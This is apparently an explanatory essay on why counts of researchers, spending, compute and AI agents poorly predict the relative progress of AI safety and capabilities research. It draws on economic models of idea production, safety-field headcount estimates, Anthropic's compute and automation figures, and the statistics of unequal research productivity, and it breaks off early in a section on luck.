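# Why counts of researchers and spending poorly predict progress in AI safety and capabilities

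## What an input count measures and what it is asked to predict

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two categories. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost, for example by finding a cheaper way to train a model. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended and to detect or limit harm, for example with a test that reveals whether a model deceives its users. Much work doesn't fit neatly into either category, and researchers dispute the boundary. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments, but they concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to pick out exactly the work that ends up improving capabilities.

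People who expect AI systems to become more dangerous as they become more powerful want to know whether safety research is keeping up. Progress in safety and capabilities is hard to observe, so people compare staff, budgets and computing power ("compute"), which are easier to observe. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and took this as a sign of a disturbing imbalance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that safety work took 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A reader who assumes the other 94 percent went to capabilities work gets a ratio of almost sixteen to one, and may conclude that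 capabilities are advancing sixteen times as fast as safety. That follows only if several conditions hold at once.

### Inputs, activity and progress

An input is anything that goes into research, such as people, money, compute or the labour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Output is the progress that results. Activity comes between the two and consists of the papers, experiments and code that researchers produce. Activity is much easier to count than progress and is often mistaken for it.

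Suppose a company runs a thousand experiments on training methods. Its staff and chips are inputs, the experiments are activity, and progress would be a fall in the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of AI that speeds up its own development, uses this measure of progress and calls it algorithmic efficiency. It reports that the training time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

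The monitors that watch Anthropic's internal agents are an example from safety. Infobae reports that they screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. These figures measure the monitors' activity. The low block rate may mean that the agents seldom misbehave or that the monitors miss most of what they should catch, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Progress would be a rise in the share of harmful actions that the monitors catch at a fixed rate of false alarms. Measuring that would require planting harmful actions and counting how many get through.

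Economists who study research take some care to separate inputs from outputs. For medicine, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats papers and clinical trials as inputs, although many studies treat papers as output. It measures output in years of life saved.

AI agents make it easier to confuse inputs with progress. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If an agent writes ten thousand lines of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the AI's share of the work rises, but the company may make no more progress than before.

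### Three questions, one number

People use counts to answer three different questions, often without noticing when they move from one to another.

A count of researchers directly measures the size of the effort, once people agree on whom to include. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the staff of technical safety organisations in full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) and finds the most in empirical topics such as the alignment of language models, jailbreaks and robustness. Such a count may be enough for a funder deciding where to put money or a student looking for a job.

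Predicting how fast the field is advancing from an input count requires a known link between inputs and progress, because the count measures only the inputs. Policy proposals now rely heavily on that link. Westover and Sheffield want a definition under which restricting compute for capabilities work would substantially slow AI progress. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a similar scheme with a company whose capabilities research falls from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent. The resulting slowdown depends on how well its researchers can work with less compute. If each researcher needs a fixed quota of compute to do anything, research effort drops by about 70 percent. If they can make up for missing experiments with more careful thought, it drops by less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*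 proposes compute allocation as one of three measures. Anthropic hopes to correlate inputs such as compute with outputs such as capabilities, and sensibly treats the link as something still to be established.

Olson worries about whether safety is gaining on capabilities. This is the hardest question to answer with an input count, because it requires a link from inputs to progress in both fields and a scale for comparing the results.

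### The research equation

Economists write the link between inputs and progress as a production function for ideas. In the form that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI companies, it reads:

progress = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the field's existing knowledge or, for Whitfill and Wu, the quality of a company's algorithms. Progress is how much A rises in a given period. K is research compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. L is labour. Spending has no separate variable because it works by buying K and L.

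F combines compute and labour into a single quantity, effective research effort. Whitfill and Wu assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the effort. The effect of doubling only one depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. One of their two estimates of σ implies that compute and labour are substitutes, and the other implies that they are complements.

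The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the diminishing returns to adding effort all at once, as people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same result. Doubling progress takes twice the effort at λ = 1 and four times the effort at λ = 0.5.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge, A, affects the search for more. At φ = 1, constant effort raises A by a constant percentage each year. Below 1, the percentage gains from constant effort shrink over time, which is what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find. Above 1, the percentage gains grow.

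The productivity factor, θ (theta), covers everything else, including how tractable the problems are, how good the tools are, and how well researchers choose what to work on. Its value also depends on the units used to measure A.

Now write the equation once for capabilities and once for safety, and divide. With constant returns, F(K, L) equals L multiplied by a term that depends only on compute per researcher. The ratio of progress therefore equals the ratio of headcounts if:

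1. θ is the same in both fields;
2. A^φ is the same, so that accumulated knowledge helps or hinders both equally;
3. F has the same form in both, and researchers in both have the same compute per head;
4. λ equals 1 in both;
5. a person in one count supplies as much labour as a person in the other.

Without these conditions, the two ratios could still agree, but only if the errors happened to cancel. In an invented example, capabilities has ten researchers for each one in safety throughout. If all five conditions hold, capabilities progress is ten times as fast. If only λ changes, to 0.5 in both fields, the ratio falls to 3.2. If λ is 1 but each capabilities researcher has four times the compute of a safety researcher, and compute and labour count equally in F with σ = 1, the ratio is 20. With both changes together, it is about 4.5.

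The third condition almost certainly fails. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models. So the 6 percent figure would be a poor guide to safety's share of progress even if everyone agreed on what counts as safety.

### Two fields without a common unit

The first two conditions have a deeper problem. θ can be "the same" in both fields only if progress in both is measured in the same unit, and no such unit exists. Capabilities progress might be measured by compute saved or by the length of task a model can finish, and safety progress by the share of sabotage attempts caught. Nobody can say how many percentage points of sabotage caught equal a halving of training compute. Changing either unit changes θ and the ratio between the fields, even if the research itself is the same.

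A model can put progress in safety and capabilities on a single scale by assumption. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company in which capability research advances the frontier while safety research builds knowledge that reduces later hazard, and a regulator who cares about the total risk of catastrophe. Both kinds of research can then be compared by their effect on that risk, but the comparison depends on how the model is calibrated. In Gan's baseline, one policy of extra safety compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is assumed to be. This is useful for comparing policies, but it does not measure how fast safety research is progressing.

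Each field's speed can still be compared with its own earlier speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for capabilities at Anthropic in 2026, using the company's internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years to October 2025. METR cautioned that the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks that a machine can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The company also redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder for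 others to check.

Still, unlike a headcount, "twice as fast as last year" is a claim about progress. A matching figure for safety would show which field had sped up more. But safety could triple its speed from a very low start and still fall far short of what the systems require.

### Eighteen times the effort, the same speed

A count can mislead even within one field, where the problem of common units does not arise. Computer chips are the clearest case. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as an output's growth rate divided by the number of researchers producing it. If that ratio stays constant, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of researchers, so a headcount predicts the speed of progress.

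"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures output by Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth of 35 percent a year. It measures input by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment by the average earnings of college-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired at that wage. This is better than a raw headcount because a weaker researcher on a lower salary adds less to it.

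Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose by a factor of 18 while the growth rate of chip density stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Had productivity held constant, the doubling time for chip density would have shrunk from two years to about six weeks. The journal version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the same headline figure.

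The factor of 18 depends on which research one counts. Some firms' research shifted away from semiconductors. For example, semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the factor was 8. A broader count gave 26. Intel alone gave 347, mostly because it was tiny in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Every count shows an increase, but defensible counts of the same industry differ more than threefold, which is a reason for caution about any single ratio quoted for AI.

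Nearly every case studied showed a similar decline. Across the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, fallen slightly. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) that applied the method outside the United States.

In the model, chip growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising; had the industry stayed at its 1971 size, growth would have slowed. The rate at which research productivity declines in one field does not carry over to another. Bloom and colleagues summarise the difficulty of each field by a number β, which corresponds to 1 − φ in the research equation. β is 0.2 for chips, the mildest case of increasing difficulty in their main results, and 3.4 for the whole economy. Productivity still fell quickly in chips because the industry added researchers so quickly. In cancer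 research it rose until the mid-1980s and only then fell, so a young field may go through a period in which ideas get easier to find. Safety research could be in such a period, but we cannot tell from the chip data.

They also set λ to 1, reasoning that nobody agrees on its value and that paying by ability already corrects for some of the loss. With λ at 0.75, the decline in chips is 5.1 percent a year, so the finding of a decline does not depend on that choice.

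The more serious objection concerns what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises chip density by a fixed percentage. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues tried the alternative in which each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. With the same transistor counts, output per year then grew 1,155,546-fold, and research productivity rose 64,197-fold instead of falling 18-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects that exponential models should not be the default just because they are easy to write down. Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They call their definition a convenience and say that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

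The objection weakens the claim about ideas far more than it supports relying on headcounts. Effort rose 18-fold, while speed either did not rise or rose more than a million-fold, depending on the scale. Neither result matches the rise in effort. The objection does affect comparisons of a field with its own past, because progress that is twice as fast on one scale may be no faster on another. Anyone making such a comparison has to name the scale and keep to it.

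Guzey and colleagues also tried to remove the decline by adjusting the inputs. They started from the count of 8, halved it because semiconductors have found uses outside computer chips, divided by four for a supposed loss of talent to software, and halved it again for ageing, bureaucratic firms. With these adjustments, chip ideas became twice as easy to find. They offer this as an exercise and say they find constant research productivity implausible. The talent step looks weakest, since Bloom and colleagues' measure already gives less weight to researchers who earn less. Still, the exercise shows that a few assumptions about who the researchers are can change a count by a factor of sixteen.

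Chips are a narrow technology, and AI might differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that also put φ below 1 for software and AI algorithms, so the same effort should yield shrinking percentage gains there too. They also add a feedback loop that chip-making in the 1970s lacked, in which better AI helps find the next improvement. METR guesses that much of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from AI itself, which employee counts leave out.

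## Counting the people, and now the AI agents, in each field

Counting even the people is hard. Stephen McAleese compiled the count in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* largely by hand. He found safety organisations through Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites. For each organisation he recorded a founding year, one research category and an estimate of its full-time equivalents (FTEs). He based the estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and he calls the final figures intuitive guesses.

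His technical list has 70 organisations and 645 FTEs. Excluding organisations that had closed leaves 620 FTEs, or about 600. A separate list of 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy adds 489 FTEs, or about 500. Another posted version of the same analysis has 604 FTEs for the technical list and 500 for the other, so ordinary revisions to the lists move the totals by 2 or 3 percent.

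Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese agreed that this was a mistake. Deleting the 10 leaves 610 active FTEs and deleting the 40 leaves 580, so the duplicate inflated the total by 2 or 7 percent. The two guesses also differ fourfold, and a reader asked whether one covered the core team and the other the volunteers at its hackathons. If so, the total depends on whether weekend volunteers count as part of the field.

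Counting by organisation causes bigger errors. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted the staff of self-described safety organisations rather than everyone who works on safety. Many academics do safety work without using the label. Chinese groups were also largely missing, including some that do use it. The researcher would also have put the Center at 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. McAleese accepted the point about labels. His count leaves out, for example, the half an FTE contributed by a researcher who splits the week between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks.

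Some entries are too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs on the policy list, guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. The Berkeley researcher still expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems likely because any organisation McAleese missed is left out of the total entirely.

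### How fast the safety field is growing

McAleese had made a similar count in 2022, and the model he fitted then predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He counted 620, so the forecast was 22 percent too low. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the field grew faster than expected, because his later count also included more of the people who were already in it. One reader noticed that his figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between the two analyses. The reader reasoned that if each new search turns up groups that had been working for years, the true current figure is probably 50 to 100 percent higher than his count, or between 930 and 1,240.

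That inference is weaker than it looks, because McAleese changed his method as well as his list. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew linearly to its present size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. His 2025 estimate therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This method raises the early figures even if no organisations are added to the list.

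It also lowers the estimated growth rate. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical FTEs is 21 percent a year, while his rounded totals of 300 for 2022 and 600 for 2025 imply 26 percent. The higher rate is also flawed, because the 2022 count missed organisations that the later one included.

Another reader compared the 21 percent for safety with a guess of 30 to 40 percent a year for capabilities. The comparison is poor evidence that safety is falling behind, because distortions in both rates widen the gap. The guess for capabilities rested on the number of machine-learning papers, which measures activity, and on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Those employees include sales staff, whose numbers can grow quickly without adding any research. The backdating also holds down the rate for safety.

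### Safety staff as a share of the companies

When the laboratories declined to give Olson staff figures, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports an estimated 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

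Glass.ai counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts, people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and staff with generic titles such as "member of technical staff" who might work on safety. It also counted work on security and on preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The companies still called the estimate too low, but they again declined to give their own figures, so outsiders can't check the objection.

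Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while McAleese found 40. Anthropic told Olson that even 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing the risks of advanced AI. McAleese's count includes 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Replacing that figure with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 620 to about 900, although the two counts use different definitions and Glass.ai's includes xAI.

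The count of 11,000 employees is a worse guide to capabilities research than the count of 373 is to safety, because many of the 11,000 work in sales. Olson's column doesn't break down the staff by role, but the companies' job postings give a rough indication. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the open roles at the leading laboratories in early March 2026, the same month as the column. Sales and related work made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, while research made up 12 percent and 7 percent.

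Suppose that the staff of all four companies had the same mix as these openings, with about 30 percent in sales and 10 percent in research. The safety share then depends heavily on whom one compares the 373 with:

| Comparison group | People | Safety share | Others per safety worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 11,000 | 3.4% | 28 |
| All except sales | 7,700 | 4.8% | 20 |
| Research only | 1,100 | 34% | 2 |

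The last row surely overstates safety's relative size. It counts all 373 people as researchers, though Glass.ai's search was too broad for that to be true, and it excludes engineers who build training systems. Job advertisements are also a poor guide to existing staff, as Denain and Hutcheson warn. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings may not exist yet. A year earlier, sales roles made up only 17 percent of openings at Anthropic and 18 percent at OpenAI, so sales probably accounted for a smaller share of existing staff than of the new openings. Google DeepMind may have few salespeople to remove from the count, since Google's own sales organisation distributes its Gemini models.

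For these reasons, removing sales staff probably changes the ratio less than the second row suggests. Most of the uncertainty is about the remaining employees, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the engineers and product staff do capabilities research.

The total also changes quickly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). If OpenAI did this and nothing else changed, safety's share across the four companies would fall from 3.4 to 2.6 percent. That fall could happen without the companies cutting back on safety or capabilities research surging, because OpenAI might mostly have hired sales staff.

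### Work that serves both fields

Even with a full staff list, anyone counting researchers would have to decide how to classify people whose work helps both safety and capabilities. The best-known example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it far more useful to paying customers.

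Evaluations have a similar double use. A developer may learn of a danger by testing whether a model can break into computer systems, and the test also gives the developer a score to improve. Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, might one day reveal that a model is deceiving its users, and the same understanding might show engineers why a training method works and how to make it cheaper.

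Much of the count in McAleese's technical list depends on these cases. The organisations he filed under interpretability have 122 FTEs and those under evaluations have 100, which together make up 36 percent of the active total. The split is rough because he gave each organisation a single category, so all 40 Anthropic researchers he counted fall under interpretability.

McAleese didn't count capabilities researchers, so suppose for illustration that there are 5,000, 500 of whom train models on human feedback. Under his labels, there are 8 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. A narrow definition of safety might include only work with no obvious use for capabilities. That would move the 222 interpretability and evaluation researchers to capabilities, leaving 398 in safety and a ratio of 13 to 1. A broad definition might keep those 222 in safety and add the 500 who train models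 on human feedback, for a ratio of 4 to 1. The ratio more than triples from the broad definition to the narrow one, although everyone does the same work under both.

Companies have reason to prefer the broad definition of safety work, though that doesn't make it wrong. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic counts alignment, interpretability and evaluation as safety when it divides up its compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimate of safety compute conservative, but someone who thinks interpretability mostly helps capabilities would consider the estimate too high.

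One could classify work by its purpose or its effect. Purpose is easier to establish at the time, but it puts an interpretability researcher in safety even if her discovery later halves the cost of training. Effect is closer to what people worried about the race want to know, but it isn't known until the results are in, and by then the count is out of date. Splitting people's time between the fields would help with the mixed cases, but job titles don't show how people spend their weeks. Anthropic told Olson that safety was embedded across its key teams. If that's true, individual employees there work on both safety and capabilities.

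### Thirty thousand agents

Headcounts also assume that people do the work, but AI agents now do some of it, as Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development shows. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That figure excludes agents on other platforms.

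Anthropic's human staff is much smaller. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over twelve months. These figures imply a staff of about 5,000 or slightly more, including salespeople, so the platform had roughly six agents per employee.

The FTE can't put people and agents on one scale, because it measures a person's working week and agents don't have one. If the 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people on forty-hour weeks, but that would not give Anthropic the research labour of 126,000 people. One agent may spend a day on an experiment while another corrects a line of code, and several may pursue the same idea without adding to each other's results. The number of agents can also rise by thousands in a day if the company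 has spare chips, whereas hiring thousands of researchers takes years.

Adding agents to a count of people requires an exchange rate between them, and nobody has a good one. The choice of rate changes even the balance between safety and capabilities. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work took 12 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven research and development in one week of July, twice safety's share of all research and development compute. If the agents divide in the same proportion, 3,600 of them work on safety. Glass.ai counts 119 safety staff, out of 5,000 employees, so safety has 2.4 percent of the workforce without agents. Its share rises to 2.9 percent if each agent counts as a hundredth of a person, 6 percent at a tenth of a person, and almost 11 percent at one whole person.

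These figures are only illustrative, because the 119 dates from March, when the company was smaller, and safety agents may use more or less compute than others. But the safety share varies more than fourfold depending on a conversion rate that nobody has measured.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI agents do, rather than how many agents there are. The company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated its research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. More than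 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work. Other laboratories also have no standard method to follow, so a figure of 26 percent from one of them might measure something different.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't show how much labour the AI adds, because the levels describe who does the work, not how much human time it saves. Suppose that supervising an AL4 task takes a fifth of the time a person once needed to do it. If work at AL3 saves no time, staff could get through about 1.3 times as much work as before. If work at AL3 takes half the former time, the figure is about 2.1. Both scenarios are invented, and both fit the published index. They also assume a fixed list of tasks, although AI changes what work a company does.

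Other measures of the AI's contribution differ far more. Mint reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models produced a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

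The three numbers have different baselines, so they don't measure exactly the same change, but their order makes sense. Code output measures activity, and an engineer who produces 45 times as much code may need only a little of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Of the three numbers, only METR's concerns progress, and it covers only capabilities.

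Under the research equation, the employees could be right about their own productivity without the company advancing 12 times as fast, depending on how progress scales with labour. If progress rose in proportion to labour, a 1.9-fold speed-up would take 1.9 times the labour, and the poll answers would be about six times too high. If the parallelisation exponent λ were 0.5, it would take 3.6 times the labour. If λ were about 0.26, a twelvefold increase in labour would produce only a 1.9-fold speed-up. A shortage of compute for experiments could have the same effect, so we can't tell from METR's figure alone how many extra researchers the agents are worth.

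## How unequal researchers' output is, and when that spoils a count

A ratio of headcounts can stand in for a ratio of progress only if a person in one field supplies as much labour as a person in the other. Individual researchers supply unequal amounts, with some publishing one paper in their lives and others publishing hundreds. Whether that spoils a count depends on how large the differences are, how long they last and how many people the count covers.

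### A century of counting papers

In his classic study *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists whose surnames began with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, and of 1,325 physicists listed in a historical handbook. The number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². So for every hundred people with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten.

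Suppose 1,000 authors follow this inverse-square law exactly and nobody writes more than 100 papers:

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers written | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 612 | 19% |
| 2 | 153 | 306 | 10% |
| 3 | 68 | 204 | 6% |
| 4 | 38 | 153 | 5% |
| 5 to 9 | 71 | 456 | 14% |
| 10 to 100 | 58 | 1,442 | 45% |

Fewer than 6 percent of the authors write almost half of the papers. Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 adds only about five people to the bottom row but increases the total number of papers by more than 40 percent. With no cap, the average number of papers per author would be infinite.

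William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, offered an explanation for unequal output in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He looked at publication records from laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven and argued that producing a paper requires several abilities. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, respond well to criticism, submit the paper and persist through the journal's corrections. If these abilities multiply, someone 50 percent better than a colleague at all eight would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

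Shockley's argument also implies that output should be roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output across researchers. If s is 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median produces 2.7 times the median, and if s is 1.5, she produces 4.5 times the median. With eight independent abilities, s is 1 if a researcher one standard deviation above the median in any one ability has an advantage of about 42 percent in it.

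Much larger datasets have confirmed the inequality. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, assembled 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Their research samples counted papers by 490,185 authors in the leading journals of 54 disciplines. In 94 percent of all the samples, a power law fitted better than a normal bell curve. (A power law is a distribution in which the number of people producing more than some amount x falls in proportion to a fixed power of x, as in Lotka's data.)

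*The Skewness of Scientific Productivity* (Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, 2014) covers 7.7 million articles from 2003 to 2011, which an algorithm matched to 9.6 million people in 30 fields. On average across the fields, 69 percent of these people published a single article in the nine years, while the most prolific 5.9 percent accounted for 35 percent of the articles. A lognormal distribution with s of about 1.2 would give the top 5.9 percent the same share.

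Single-article authors probably include many students who soon left research, and the matching algorithm sometimes splits one person's work among several apparent authors. But output is also unequal among more productive researchers. When Ruiz-Castillo and Costas kept only people who had published more than their field's average, the top 8.8 percent of that group accounted for 31 percent of its articles.

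Co-authorship also distorts the figures. Lotka credited a joint paper only to its senior author, whereas Ruiz-Castillo and Costas gave every co-author full credit, which partly explains how one physicist had 1,547 articles in nine years. Some physics papers have more than 3,000 authors. Earlier researchers had found that Lotka's law breaks down when co-authors split the credit. But Ruiz-Castillo and Costas's main result, that the distribution has a very similar shape from one field to the next, still holds when credit is split.

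That similarity gives some reason to expect output to be about as unequal in safety as in capabilities. The average number of papers, however, differs between fields. Astronomers averaged 8.2 articles in the nine years and people in several social sciences about 1.5, a difference that reflects publishing habits at least as much as progress.

### How heavy is the tail?

O'Boyle and Aguinis found that a power law fit their data better than a bell curve, but other lopsided distributions might also have done so, and their comparison did little to separate a power law from a lognormal. Aguinis, Joo and Bradley later compared seven kinds of distribution in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017). In most samples, the best fit was a distribution whose tail thins out faster than a power law's.

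*Heavy-tailed distribution of the number of papers within scientific journals* examined papers per author within single journals and reached the same conclusion. It proposed that authors who have already published in a journal are more likely to publish there again. This process would produce a power law if it ran forever, but careers end, which shortens the tail.

Under this mechanism, an author whose early papers happened to be accepted would pull ahead of an equally able colleague. So a lopsided distribution could come from Shockley's multiplied skills or from early luck that compounds, and we can't tell which from the distribution alone.

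Paper counts also measure activity rather than progress, and the spread depends on the measure chosen. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas also calculated each author's average citations per article, which had almost no correlation (0.02) with the number of articles. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 1 and 2 for articles in 26 of the 30 fields and averaged 2.14 for citations per article. If both measures were lognormal, these would correspond to s of about 0.8 to 1.3 for articles and 1.3 for citations per article.

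Total citations are the product of the two, so if they really were independent, s for total citations would be about 1.6 to 1.8. This range is rough because 17 percent of authors had no citations and a lognormal distribution can't include zeros. It still suggests that s = 1.5 is a reasonable high value to test, with s = 1 as a moderate one.

### What the spread does to an average

For a lognormal distribution, the share of total output that comes from the top researchers has a simple formula:

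share = Φ(s − z)

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, and z is how many standard deviations above the median the top group begins: 2.33 for the top 1 percent and 1.28 for the top 10 percent. The formula holds because weighting each researcher by output shifts the bell curve of log output to the right by s standard deviations without changing its width. With s = 1, the top 1 percent begins only 1.33 standard deviations above the centre of the shifted curve, so it produces 9 percent of total output.

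A different formula governs how far a team's average output is likely to stray from the average of the pool its members came from. If the members are a random draw, the standard error, as a fraction of the pool's average, is

error = √(e^(s²) − 1) / √n

where n is the size of the team. The numerator is the coefficient of variation of one person's output, and averaging over n people divides it by √n. The rows below use the rough size of an average organisation in McAleese's list of technical safety groups (9 people), his estimate for Anthropic (40), his total for the field (about 600) and the illustrative 5,000 capabilities researchers from the previous section.

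| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from top 1% | 3% | 9% | 20% |
| Share of output from top 10% | 22% | 39% | 59% |
| Chance error, 9 people | 18% | 44% | 97% |
| Chance error, 40 people | 8% | 21% | 46% |
| Chance error, 600 people | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Chance error, 5,000 people | 0.8% | 2% | 4% |

Unequal output among researchers distorts a headcount comparison much more between two small teams than between two large fields. If s = 1.5 and two teams of 40 are drawn at random from the same pool, one team would produce more than twice as much as the other in roughly a quarter of cases. For 600 safety researchers and 5,000 capabilities researchers, the combined chance error in the ratio is only about 13 percent, so a headcount ratio of 8.3 to 1 would typically correspond to an output ratio between about 7.3 and 9.4 to 1. The choice of whether to count interpretability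 and human-feedback training as safety changed the headcount ratio much more, from 4 to 1 up to 13 to 1.

The result would hold without the lognormal assumption, because for a group of a given size the error depends only on the coefficient of variation. In most of Ruiz-Castillo and Costas's fields, that coefficient is between 1 and 2, so a group of 600 would have a chance error of 4 to 8 percent and a group of 40 an error of 16 to 32 percent. In physics and materials science, the coefficient is above 3, so the errors would be close to those in the s = 1.5 column.

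A count can mislead even in large fields. With s = 1.5, the top six people in a 600-person field produce a fifth of its output, so if they left, the count would fall by 1 percent and output by 20 percent. More seriously, the formula assumes that both fields draw researchers at random from the same pool. If stronger researchers tend to choose one field over the other, the resulting error doesn't shrink as the fields grow.

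### Lasting ability and luck

Some of a researcher's output in a year or a decade is due to luck, which the calculations so far leave out. An experiment may work at the first attempt, or a rival group may publish the same result a week earlier.

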